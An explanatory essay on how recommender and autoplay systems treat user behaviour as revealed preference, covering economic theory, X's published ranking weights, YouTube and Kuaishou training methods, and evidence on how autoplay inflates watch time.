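# Revealed preference as a training signal for recommender and autoplay systems

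## What does it mean to learn from revealed preference?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for a particular user. Such systems determine what people see first and next on YouTube, TikTok, Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and most other large platforms (Brown, *Recommended Selves*, 2026), which billions of people use. The systems learn mainly from records of behaviour: what a user clicked, how long they watched, whether they came back the next day. Treating these records as a guide to what people want relies on what economists call revealed preference, a preference inferred from what a person chooses or does.

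Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a party to illustrate the difficulty of inferring preferences from behavior. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest enjoys chips and refills the bowl. The guest empties it again and goes home wishing they had eaten fewer. The host's conclusion was reasonable, since some guests do love chips and want more. But another guest may hope, even as the host refills the bowl, that it will end up across the room. Both guests leave an empty bowl, so the host can't tell them apart by looking at it. The food also matters, because refilling a bowl of salad will seldom do any harm.

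Views are a better guide to value for some content than for other content. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views and be worth little to the people who click on it. They deliberately give the host in their story no bad motives. The formal model they build on it describes a platform that cares only about its users' well-being and still goes wrong, because it mistakes behaviour for preference. Advertising revenue may make things worse in practice, but the inference from behaviour to preference needs examining in its own right.

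### Samuelson's test

Early consumer theory explained purchases by the pleasure they brought, which nobody could observe. Economists of the 1930s replaced amounts of pleasure with a ranking of better and worse, and then tried to do without the mental ranking as well. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes each step as an attempt to give the theory firmer empirical ground. Paul Samuelson took the last step in 1938, when he proposed to "start anew" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006) and define preference by choice. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he recalled being bothered by a circular argument. Economists said that people maximise their satisfaction, and when asked what satisfaction was, they answered that people would not have acted as they did unless it satisfied them. Samuelson wanted a claim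 that observed prices and purchases could refute.

An observer who sees only a person's choices can recover a ranking of the options if those choices are consistent, but no fixed ranking will fit inconsistent choices. The weak axiom of revealed preference states the minimum requirement for consistency: a person who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not available. For a shopper, "available" means affordable at the day's prices.

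Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on fruit in each of two weeks. Bundle A is 2 apples and 4 pears; bundle B is 4 apples and 2 pears.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of A | Cost of B | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | $10 | $8 | A |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | $8 | $10 | B |

In week 1 the shopper bought A when B would have left $2 in change, so A ranks above B. In week 2 the shopper bought B when A would have left $2 in change, so B ranks above A. No single ranking on which more fruit is better than less is consistent with both purchases, so the shopper has violated the axiom. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two weeks' prices, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the bundles bought, and *p*·*x* is the cost of a bundle at given prices, the axiom forbids observing both *p*₁·*x*₂ < *p*₁·*x*₁ and *p*₂·*x*₁ < *p*₂·*x*₂. Had apples cost $1 and pears $3 in week 2, A would have cost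 $14, which the shopper could not have afforded, so buying B would not have contradicted the week 1 choice.

Comparing purchases two at a time is enough to detect inconsistent choices when there are only two goods. With more goods, a shopper can pass every such comparison and still choose in a cycle, buying A over B, B over C and C over A. Samuelson suspected that ruling out these longer cycles would complete the theory but could not prove it, and he credits Hendrik Houthakker, whose strong axiom of 1950 ruled them out. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 made the idea a practical test. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem for any finite list of prices and purchases. If the list contains no cycle in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought, then there is a utility function (a rule that gives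 every bundle a number, higher for better) under which each purchase was the best the shopper could afford. A computer can check this condition quickly. An observer who has only prices and purchases can therefore construct a ranking that explains them, though other rankings may fit equally well.

### What the theory assumes

A ranking that explains someone's choices need not be a ranking of what is good for them. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person whose happiness scientists could measure exactly and who, because of a fault in mental processing or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that brings the least happiness. This person's choices are perfectly consistent and pass every test above, but the ranking recovered from them is the reverse of the ranking by happiness. Inferring well-being from choices requires assuming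 that the ranking behind a person's behaviour is the same as the ranking in the person's mind, and no amount of choice data can establish that.

The theory also requires knowing the menu of options, because we can say that someone chose A over B only if B was on offer and they knew it. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that the chooser prefers A, but the chooser never opened the files and always takes whichever is on top. This behaviour is familiar from scrolling through ranked lists of videos. The menu can also change what a choice means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor who would happily stay at a friend's house for tea goes home once the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the menu reverses the visitor's choice between tea and going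 home, which is sensible because the offer reveals something about the friend.

The person in the pile-of-files example also fails to meet the condition of deliberation. A choice is evidence about the options to the extent that the chooser compared them. Tastes must also stay the same, at least while the observer collects data. The shopper in the table might have come to like pears less between the two weeks, in which case both purchases were sensible and the "violation" reflects a change in taste. Recommender systems add the complication of preference shift, in which what the system shows a user changes what the user wants.

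Receipts come closer to meeting these conditions than viewing logs do. A receipt lists prices, and the observer sometimes knows the buyer's budget too. A platform's log records the video that the user watched and perhaps the thumbnails around it, but not the other options the user gave up, such as reading a book, making a phone call or sleeping for another hour.

### From ratings to logs

The first recommender systems asked people for their opinions. Tapestry, which researchers at Xerox PARC presented in 1992, let users record their reactions to documents so that others could use those reactions as filters, according to 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026). Resnick and Varian (1997) gave the field its name in *Recommender Systems*, where they described a typical system as one in which "people provide recommendations as inputs", which the software then combines and passes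 on to suitable recipients. Varian, an economist, later surveyed Samuelson's theory in *Revealed Preference* (2006).

Schnabel (2020) describes the two sources of data that designers now choose between. Explicit feedback is what the system asks users for, such as a star rating or a label. Implicit feedback is what it passively records, such as clicks, hovering and scrolling. Unlike ratings, logs require no effort from users, but they give people little control over which of their actions will count, and a new user doesn't have any yet. Logs appeal to platforms because every user who does anything leaves one, including the many who would never rate a film.

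Engagement is the general word for recorded interactions such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. It becomes a training signal when engineers fit a model to predict or increase it. The practice has also borrowed vocabulary from economics. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a mathematical study of users who coordinate to promote content, calls its table of every user's inferred rating of every item the "revealed preferences" matrix, and the entries stand for watch time, views, likes and comments. Engagement is the core of what real platforms optimise for, but Brown repeats the observation that none optimises for it alone. The scoring formula, a weighted sum that combines several predicted actions into one rank score, usually also includes penalties for things like fake accounts and clickbait.

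Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Retention, meaning whether a user comes back to the platform on a later day, looks more trustworthy than a click because the user has had time to think. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix data, says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. That is plausible, but it is still an inference from behaviour, since users who regret the time they spent on a platform may also come back.

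Platforms also use engagement to judge product changes. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the averages. For example, it might test autoplay, a default by which the next item starts unless the user stops it. If the group with autoplay watches longer, randomisation gives good grounds for saying that autoplay caused the extra viewing. But the result counts as evidence of an improvement only if the company assumes that more viewing means more satisfied viewers. Kleinberg and colleagues compare autoplay to a host who automatically refills the food, which is fine for salad but a problem for chips.

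### One viewer at midnight

A man tells a friend that he likes documentaries and plans to be asleep by eleven. At midnight he is three episodes into a crime series. His revealed preference, inferred from his viewing log, is for crime series over documentaries and, on a strict reading, over sleep. What he told his friend is his stated preference, the kind a person reports when asked. His reflective preference is what he would endorse after informed and unhurried thought, which can't be determined from the log or from what he told his friend.

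People say things to look good, sometimes to themselves, so the lunchtime version isn't necessarily the one to trust. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, compares his own "pretentious blathering" about music with the record of what he actually plays, and grants that economists are partly right to trust the record. On reflection, the man might decide that one episode after a late shift does him good, that three are too many, and that he mentions documentaries mostly because they sound better. Philosophers have several accounts of what such reflection should involve. The practical problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of one of them, is that there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

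A platform that says it gives people what they want has chosen one of these meanings, whether or not anyone there noticed. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, think that the research field has mostly not noticed. The usual account is that a recommender system estimates users' preferences and then recommends items that are good for them. This justifies the system by its contribution to welfare, which here means how well people's preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that the behavioural sciences have since overtaken. Their criticism is a little harsh, because the usual approach does at least help people find good calculus tutorials. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment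 by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial but uneven gains over a plain bestseller list. However, the gains were in consumer surplus, which economists usually estimate from choices, so the result alone doesn't show that choices track welfare.

Unlike the host, who had one guest to understand, a platform has millions of users and adds their behaviour together. The engagement-driven platform in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, for example, seeks the largest total across all users and items. Even if every entry in that total accurately reflected what one person wanted, the total could be a poor guide to what is good for everyone, because choices have externalities, effects on others that the chooser does not take into account. Someone who shares a furious post may sincerely want to share it, but other people have to live with the argument that follows.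 Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that accurate prediction of individuals can coexist with bad results for society. For any system that learns from what people do, we therefore need to ask both whether one person's behaviour shows what that person wants and whether the sum of everyone's behaviour shows what is good for them all.

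## How do today's recommenders turn behaviour into a ranking?

When a user opens a feed, the platform uses the log of their behaviour to calculate an ordered list of posts. Most platforms describe this process only in outline. Meta, for example, explains that Facebook gathers the posts a user could see and then uses thousands of signals, many of them past likes, shares and comments, to predict which posts will interest the user most. But X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed. It released the code of an earlier ranking system in 2023 and that of its current system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A larger version followed in May. In August X added the weights its live system gives to different kinds of action, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40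 times a like").

### Gathering the candidates

When a user opens the feed, the software first fetches the posts she recently liked, answered or shared and the list of accounts she follows, according to the description that X (2026) published with the May code. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies those from accounts she follows, and Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, searches posts from other accounts.

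That search covers millions of posts, too many to examine closely, so the software compares lists of numbers instead. One neural network converts the user's history into a list, and a second converts each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total means a good match. If the lists had only two entries, one for cycling and one for politics, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). Real lists have hundreds of unlabelled entries.

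According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, a few thousand candidates reach the filters. These remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked. Rules she has set herself are absolute at this stage. If she has muted a word, the filters remove every post that contains it, however much she is predicted to enjoy it. But her past behaviour has already narrowed the candidates, because a stranger's post that resembles nothing in her history will probably never reach the filters.

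### Predicting what she will do

For each remaining post, another part of Phoenix estimates the probability that she will take each action on a list. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, and X adapted it from one of them, Grok-1. The May description lists fifteen actions. X welcomes eleven of them: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling (pausing to look) and following the author. The other four are tapping "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The August code makes about sixty predictions, including how many seconds she will spend looking at the post.

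X designed the model to score each post independently of the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whatever else is in the batch, which lets X store and reuse scores. However, two posts with the same joke can both score highly, so a later step has to spread them out.

X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and relies on its transformer to work out what is relevant to a user from her history. The transformer estimates what she is likely to do, but the record of what she did can be ambiguous. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, give an example in *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation*. A viewer taps "like" when the person in an interview prefers the footballer Messi to Ronaldo, but the remaining 80% of the video is Ronaldo's highlights. A model that applies the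 like to the whole video may then recommend more videos of Ronaldo. Their own model predicts both whether a viewer will take each action and when in the video she will take it.

### One number per post

The software now has a row of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. X uses a scoring formula:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The transformer learns the probabilities from data. The weights are constants in a configuration file. Antipov and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* report these values from the August code:

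| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

This example uses two posts and invented probabilities. The first post is a photo of a friend's new dog. The user has a 10% chance of liking it, a 0.2% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of tapping "not interested". The second is a provocative claim about cyclists, for which the same chances are 4%, 3% and 0.2%.

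| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.002 × 5 = 0.010 | 0.001 × −43.2 = −0.043 | 0.017 |
| Cyclists | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.150 | 0.002 × −43.2 = −0.086 | 0.084 |

The post about cyclists scores five times as high as the post about the dog, although she is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to reject it. The difference comes from the predicted reply, which the formula weights the same whether the reply is grateful or furious. With the other weights unchanged, the weight for "not interested" would have to fall below −110 for the post about the dog to score higher. Ziv Epstein, who co-wrote a study of ragebait on X that had 715 American participants, offers a similar explanation in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He says the feed algorithm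 optimises for engagement but does not treat all types of engagement equally.

The report weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. Soon after the August release, people began to claim, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes. They had divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day. Antipov explains that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Dividing 234 by 1,000 gives 0.234, so on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

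Each weight therefore depends on both how rare an action is and how much X wants it to happen. People copy links much less often than they like posts, so the weight of 20 for copying a link, forty times the weight for a like, doesn't show that X values a copied link as highly as forty likes. An outsider would need to know how often users take each action to separate the two factors.

Other lists of X's weights still circulate, and some conflict because they come from different years. Social Media Today gives the weights from Twitter's 2023 release: 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author then engages with. According to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026), the January 2026 code did not include weights, so developers could not use it to confirm the rumoured "75x" boost for replies.

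### From score to screen

X adjusts the scores before sorting. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. When an original post comes from someone she follows and who follows her back, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20. The post about cyclists still ranks above the dog photo after these adjustments. If the friend is a mutual follow, the photo's score rises to 0.047, and if the post about cyclists comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.063.

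A further step rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike, deliberately giving up some predicted engagement for variety. The software then selects 50 posts, runs a last check for things like spam and gore, and displays 35. The extra 15 replace any posts the check removes. X adds advertisements last, and may move ordinary posts so that an advertisement doesn't appear beside something the advertiser would dislike.

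### Back into the log

The user scrolls, likes one post, opens another and closes the app. Apart from an occasional survey in the twelfth slot, X gets only behavioural data from the visit. Her actions feed back into the system by a fast route and a slow one. On the fast route, they join the history that the software fetches for her next request, so the same model may make different predictions later that day. Refreshing at once may change little, because X can reuse candidates it has already scored for up to three minutes.

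The slow route is retraining. Each displayed post becomes a training example that pairs the model's inputs with what the user did, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that its predicted probabilities move closer to the recorded actions. Some platforms retrain continuously. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's engineers train their push-notification model on new data as it streams in.

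A post that the user never saw produces no such example. If the model wrongly gives it a low score, the post stays off her screen and nothing in her log will correct the mistake. X partly compensates by trying out unfamiliar posts. It can lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. X gives up a little predicted engagement in exchange for evidence it would otherwise lack.

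People can also try to manipulate the log. Antipov reports that a hostile reaction affects ranking only if the person reacting saw the post in their home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together shouldn't have the same effect on recommendations. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training or moderation outside the scoring formula.

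### YouTube and expected watch time

X's formula needs a weight for every action. A decade earlier, YouTube's engineers had avoided choosing most of those weights by ranking videos only by how long a user was expected to watch. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the method and explains that ranking by the chance of a click often promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish.

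YouTube's engineers started from logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Its output can be read as odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A "yes" example was a video that YouTube displayed and the user clicked on, and a "no" example was one that the user didn't click on. The engineers' one change was to weight each clicked example in proportion to how long the user watched, while each unclicked example counted once. A five-minute view therefore counts as much as five one-minute views.

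Suppose YouTube displays a video *N* times to similar users, *k* of them click, and the *i*-th of these watches for *T*ᵢ minutes. Ordinary logistic regression would learn odds of *k*/(*N* − *k*). The weighted version replaces the number of clicks with the total time watched:

odds = Σ*T*ᵢ / (*N* − *k*)

Dividing top and bottom by *N* turns the top into the average watch time per display, with zeros for the people who didn't click. We can write this as *E*[*T*]. The bottom becomes 1 − *P*, where *P* is the share of users who clicked:

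odds = *E*[*T*] / (1 − *P*)

When few people click, 1 − *P* is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. If 20 out of 1,000 users click on a tutorial and watch for five minutes each, the expected watch time is 0.1 minutes per display and the odds are 100/980, or 0.102. If 60 out of 1,000 users click on a clickbait video and watch for half a minute each, the odds are 30/940, or 0.032, so the video ranks well below the tutorial despite getting three times as many clicks.

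The approximation gets worse as *P* rises. If half of all displays led to a view, the odds would be double the expected watch time. In an autoplay feed, nearly every display leads to some kind of view, so *P* is close to 1. Ranking by watch time would be biased even if the estimate were exact, because a ten-minute video that answers a question slowly can outrank a two-minute video that answers it well.

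### Behaviour as a reward

Many newer systems use a generative recommender at the first stage instead of picking from a pool of candidates. *PROMISE* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), also from Kuaishou, describes this change. The recommender produces the next item's code piece by piece, much as a language model produces text word by word. The code runs from coarse to fine, so the first piece might stand for electronics and a later one for a particular brand of headphones. Engineers train the model to reproduce the codes of items that users interacted with. If it gets the first piece wrong, the remaining pieces refine the wrong category, and the model tends to drift towards generic, popular items.

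Imitating past clicks brings back the clickbait problem. Liang and colleagues, whose model chooses videos for Kuaishou's push notifications, therefore combine imitation with reinforcement learning, in which training makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. They calculate the reward from what users did with each video they watched after opening a notification:

| What the user did | Points |
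|---|---|
| Played the video long enough to count as valid, visited the author's profile, or lingered in the comments | +2 |
| Liked, followed, shared or commented | +1 |
| Stopped after a short play | −2 |
| Tapped "dislike" | −5 |
| Reported the video | −10 |

Points add up, so a valid play with a like earns 3. The training procedure then subtracts the session's average from each video's points and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the points are. If three videos earned 3, 2 and −2, the average is 1 and the adjusted rewards are about 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. Training makes the first two videos more likely to be recommended to similar users and the third less likely.

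Because the rewards are relative, training can favour videos that the user rejected. If a user quickly abandons two videos and dislikes a third, the videos score −2, −2 and −5 points. The average is −3, so both abandoned videos get a positive reward of about 0.71, and this part of the training makes them more likely because the user rejected them less strongly than the third.

In this table a valid play is worth twice as much as a like. Engineers chose these values, as they did X's weights, but X can change a weight without retraining its model, whereas a new point value at Kuaishou takes effect only after more training. The generative model's suggestions still go to a separate ranking model, which scores them and makes the final selection.

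Liang and colleagues also tried a method closer to YouTube's, giving clicked videos more influence in training the longer users watched them. The hit rate, which is how often the code of the video a user clicked was among the model's top 100 suggestions, fell from 39.6% to 33.9%. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since a model trained to favour long views will naturally do worse at predicting clicks. The points table kept the hit rate at 39.4%.

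### Which model ships, and who sets the weights

By that measure the points table brought no improvement. Kuaishou adopted it because of an A/B test, in which the new model raised the rate of forwarding by 7.57%, of complete plays by 0.90% and of likes by 0.75%, compared with a version trained on clicks alone. The complete system raised daily active users by 0.181%. On a platform with 400 million of them, that would be about 720,000 more people a day, which is why companies care about percentages this small. Covington and his co-authors had also left the final decision to live experiments, because their results didn't always agree with tests on stored data.

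A/B tests add a second layer of learning. Software first fits a model to millions of individual actions. The company then compares whole versions of the product and keeps the ones that raise its chosen averages, which it can do without knowing why they rose. A test on watch time will favour both a version that finds better tutorials and one that serves cliffhangers at bedtime, if each raises watch time. A platform that ships only versions that raise retention will end up with a ranker suited to retention, even if no formula inside the ranker includes it.

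Li and colleagues report that their model raised watch time by 0.34%, interactions by 8.1% and retention by 0.162%, after which Kuaishou extended it to all of its traffic. Fifty launches with the same gain in watch time would together raise it by about 18%, if every gain lasted and none overlapped.

Liang and colleagues interpret the rise in likes and completed plays in their A/B test as a sign of greater satisfaction. But their reward table already rewarded likes and valid plays, so the test mostly shows that users did more of what the engineers had chosen to reward. An average can also rise while some users are worse off.

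Platforms can tune the weights by the same kind of trial and error. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust their weights frequently and Twitter had already changed its 2023 file once since publishing it. Some changes are product decisions that X announces, such as the boost for replies from people a user follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

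Other changes are visible only when someone compares one release with the next. Mick, who does this regularly, tracks the weight on "not interested" in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10% each and the last is almost exactly 5%, which suggests that someone is adjusting the weight by round percentages. The latest penalty is heavier than the week before, as Mick says, but lighter than in August relative to a like, whose weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" offset 86.4 likes in August and offsets 78.7 now.

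X has also begun to deal with authors who write posts to rank well. In November it added labels for posts that bait readers into replying, sharing or clicking. According to X, predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of a post with the reply label, though Mick could not confirm that the final setting needed for this was turned on. If it is, X now treats a reply as weaker evidence of interest when the author has baited readers into replying.

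X's latest code can predict whether a user will finish a video longer than 30 seconds, but this prediction has a weight of 0, so it has no effect on the score. Bookmarks also have a weight of 0, even though saving a post to read later is one of the more considered things a user can do in a feed.

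## What does a view under autoplay show?

Watch time feeds into most of the scores described above, and a viewer can build it up without choosing anything. On Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach. If autoplay is on, as it is by default, the episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. If it is off, the episode starts only when the viewer presses the button. The options are the same either way, but with autoplay on, the viewer has to act to stop watching rather than to continue.

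Infinite scroll, like autoplay, removes a decision to continue, though less completely. When a feed comes in numbered pages, the user has to decide to click to see page two. A feed with infinite scroll loads more posts as she nears the bottom, so she only has to keep moving her thumb. On TikTok, she swipes to start the next video before she has seen any of it. The swipe is evidence that she has finished with the current video and expects something good to follow, but it is hardly evidence about the next video itself.

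### What an act costs

Let *v* be what the next item is worth to a viewer compared with stopping, and let *c* be the effort of acting, such as finding the remote, in the same units as *v*. With autoplay off, starting the item gives her *v* − *c* and stopping gives her 0, so she starts it only if *v* > *c*. With autoplay on, letting it play gives her *v* and stopping it gives her −*c*, so she lets it play whenever *v* > −*c*. A viewer who clicks "next" therefore shows that the item is worth more than *c* to her, but one who lets it play shows only that it is worth more than −*c*, so she may have preferred to skip it.

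Here are four items with *c* = 0.2:

| Worth of item (*v*) | Autoplay off | Result for viewer | Autoplay on | Result for viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Starts it | 0.3 | Lets it play | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | Stops | 0 | Lets it play | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | Stops | 0 | Lets it play | −0.1 |
| −0.5 | Stops | 0 | Stops it | −0.2 |

The viewer watches the item worth −0.1 under autoplay, though she would never start it by hand. She isn't making a mistake, since stopping would leave her 0.2 worse off and watching leaves her only 0.1 worse off. She would slightly enjoy the item worth 0.1, but without autoplay she doesn't bother to start it.

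Autoplay makes a play weaker evidence of liking and a stop stronger evidence of dislike. When autoplay is off, a viewer who stops shows only that the next item is worth less than 0.2 to her, and she may well have liked it. When autoplay is on, stopping takes effort, so the next item must be worth less than −0.2 to a viewer who stops.

Suppose the worth of possible next items is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The viewer starts 40% of them by hand but lets 60% play under autoplay, so autoplay raises the number of views by half. One in three views under autoplay is of an item she would not have started, and one in six is of an item worth less to her than stopping. The average worth of a view falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Her average result per item, after accounting for effort, is 0.16 with or without autoplay. An A/B test on views would therefore show a 50% increase even though she was exactly as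 well off as before.

The effort of acting varies between evenings and is probably highest when the viewer is tired. A participant in an earlier study of Netflix users, quoted by UChicago News, described having to "race to turn it off". If *c* rises to 0.5, an item viewed under autoplay could be worth anything above −0.5. If the viewer has fallen asleep or left the room, we learn nothing from the view about what the item is worth, because nobody was choosing between watching and stopping.

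### How the view reaches the training log

Suppose the viewer lets a 40-minute episode worth −0.1 play to the end. Unless the platform records how the episode started, the log contains her account, the episode and 40 minutes of viewing, the same as if she had searched for the title. A model that treats long plays as positive examples will learn to recommend more episodes like it. If autoplay then starts one, she may let that play too, and the new view will seem to confirm the model's prediction.

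To label autoplay views, the software has to record what started each play. Netflix can already do this. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment on the platform, sorts plays by whether they came from recommendations, a manual search, the viewer's saved titles or the continuation of an earlier play. To measure how much viewers relied on recommendations, the researchers counted only the first play of each session, to exclude continuations.

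An analyst with one question to answer can reasonably drop autoplay continuations, but a recommender would lose a lot of useful data, since many people let the next episode play because they love the series. The recommender could instead keep them and give them less weight, but someone then has to decide how much less. The autoplay label isn't enough to set the weight, because it is the same whether the viewer was delighted with the episode or was unable to stop it.

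A platform could measure the difference by switching autoplay off for a random share of plays. In the example above, it would find that viewers let 60% of items play and start 40% by hand, and it could then train its model to predict starts by hand. Comparing people who chose to switch autoplay off with everyone else would work less well, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. A simpler option for researchers is to change the interface. *WatchLens* (2026), a platform for experiments on video recommendation, did this in a trial with thirty students so that the effects of different recommendations would appear in what the students explicitly selected.

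Recording how a play began doesn't fix every problem with watch time, because stopping a video takes effort even if the viewer started it by hand. Her click shows that she expected the video to be worth more than *c*, but the minutes she watches afterward show only that continuing was worth more than −*c*.

### Turning autoplay off on Netflix

An experiment can measure how much viewing depends on the default. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and randomly assigned 38 to turn autoplay off and 38 to keep it on. A browser extension checked the setting throughout. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared viewing during the study with the previous six months.

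| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off, relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between items in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No clear change |

Both groups watched more per day during the study than before it, but the increase was much smaller in the group without autoplay. Schaffner and colleagues attribute the general rise to people's awareness of being studied. The change in session length is easier to interpret than the change in daily viewing, because the control group's sessions stayed about as long as before while sessions in the group without autoplay became shorter.

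The study is small, and its statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared each effect with how much each group's average had varied across 164 periods of the same length in the previous six months. Neighbouring periods share nearly all their days, so they provide far fewer than 164 independent comparisons. The method also doesn't fully account for the possibility that the two groups of 38 people happened to differ in how they would respond. Only one group had to change a setting, and doing so may have made its members think about their viewing, regardless of the setting's effect.

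Still, even a tenth of this effect would be about 2 minutes a day, or 4% of the participants' earlier viewing. By comparison, the new model that Kuaishou extended to all of its traffic raised watch time by 0.34%. The two platforms are very different, but the comparison suggests that a default can change watch time much more than a better recommender does. If so, a company that uses watch time to measure satisfaction would also be measuring, to a considerable degree, the effect of its own settings.

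The time between sessions did not clearly change, so autoplay seems to have lengthened sessions without bringing people back sooner. If so, it distorts watch time more than retention. But a two-week study of 76 people can't rule out a modest effect on return visits.

The experiment does not show whether the lost viewing was worth having. By the derivation above, items that people watch only under autoplay are worth between −*c* and *c* to them, so turning it off removes some viewing they would have mildly enjoyed and some they would have mildly regretted. The viewing records can't separate the two, or even establish that anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, others had it on in the background while gaming or crocheting, and one played *Pup Academy* for a dog.

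Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* and found that autoplay and recommendations mainly undermined people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. In the study's design sessions, users wanted more control when they had come to YouTube with a specific intention. This fits the derivation, since someone who came for one bicycle repair video probably has little use for the next item. But a survey can't measure how many minutes autoplay adds. Testing this on short-video apps is also difficult, because it isn't obvious what a version of TikTok without autoplay would be.

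### The two reports of November 2026

Two expert reports in November 2026 treated features like these as a matter of public health. *Addictive online design* (2026), from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, covers the business model behind designs that capture attention, the psychology that makes them effective, the risks to users and the policies meant to limit them. The Centre calls the evidence it gathered robust, but it is cautious about harm, referring to problematic use that "might result" from such designs and to "potential risks" to wellbeing. The report also covers gaps in the evidence and points of debate.

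The other report came from an expert commission convened by the journal *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), the commission concluded that individual weakness alone can't explain excessive use. It said that infinite scroll, autoplay, personalised recommendations and notifications can encourage people to keep returning to apps. It estimated that problematic internet use may affect more than 10% of the world's population, and it called for restrictions on potentially harmful features.

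The commission acknowledged that studies define problematic use in different ways, which makes the 10% hard to pin down. It also acknowledged that cause and effect are often unclear, because poor mental health may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, is more critical in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet…* (2026) ("A commission asks for problematic internet use to be considered a global health problem"). He points out that the report came from deliberation and contains no new empirical study. In his view, the panel left out leading sceptics and selected evidence for its literature review that supported its position. He also considers "problematic internet use" too broad a category to be useful, and compares it to "problematic use of the urban environment".

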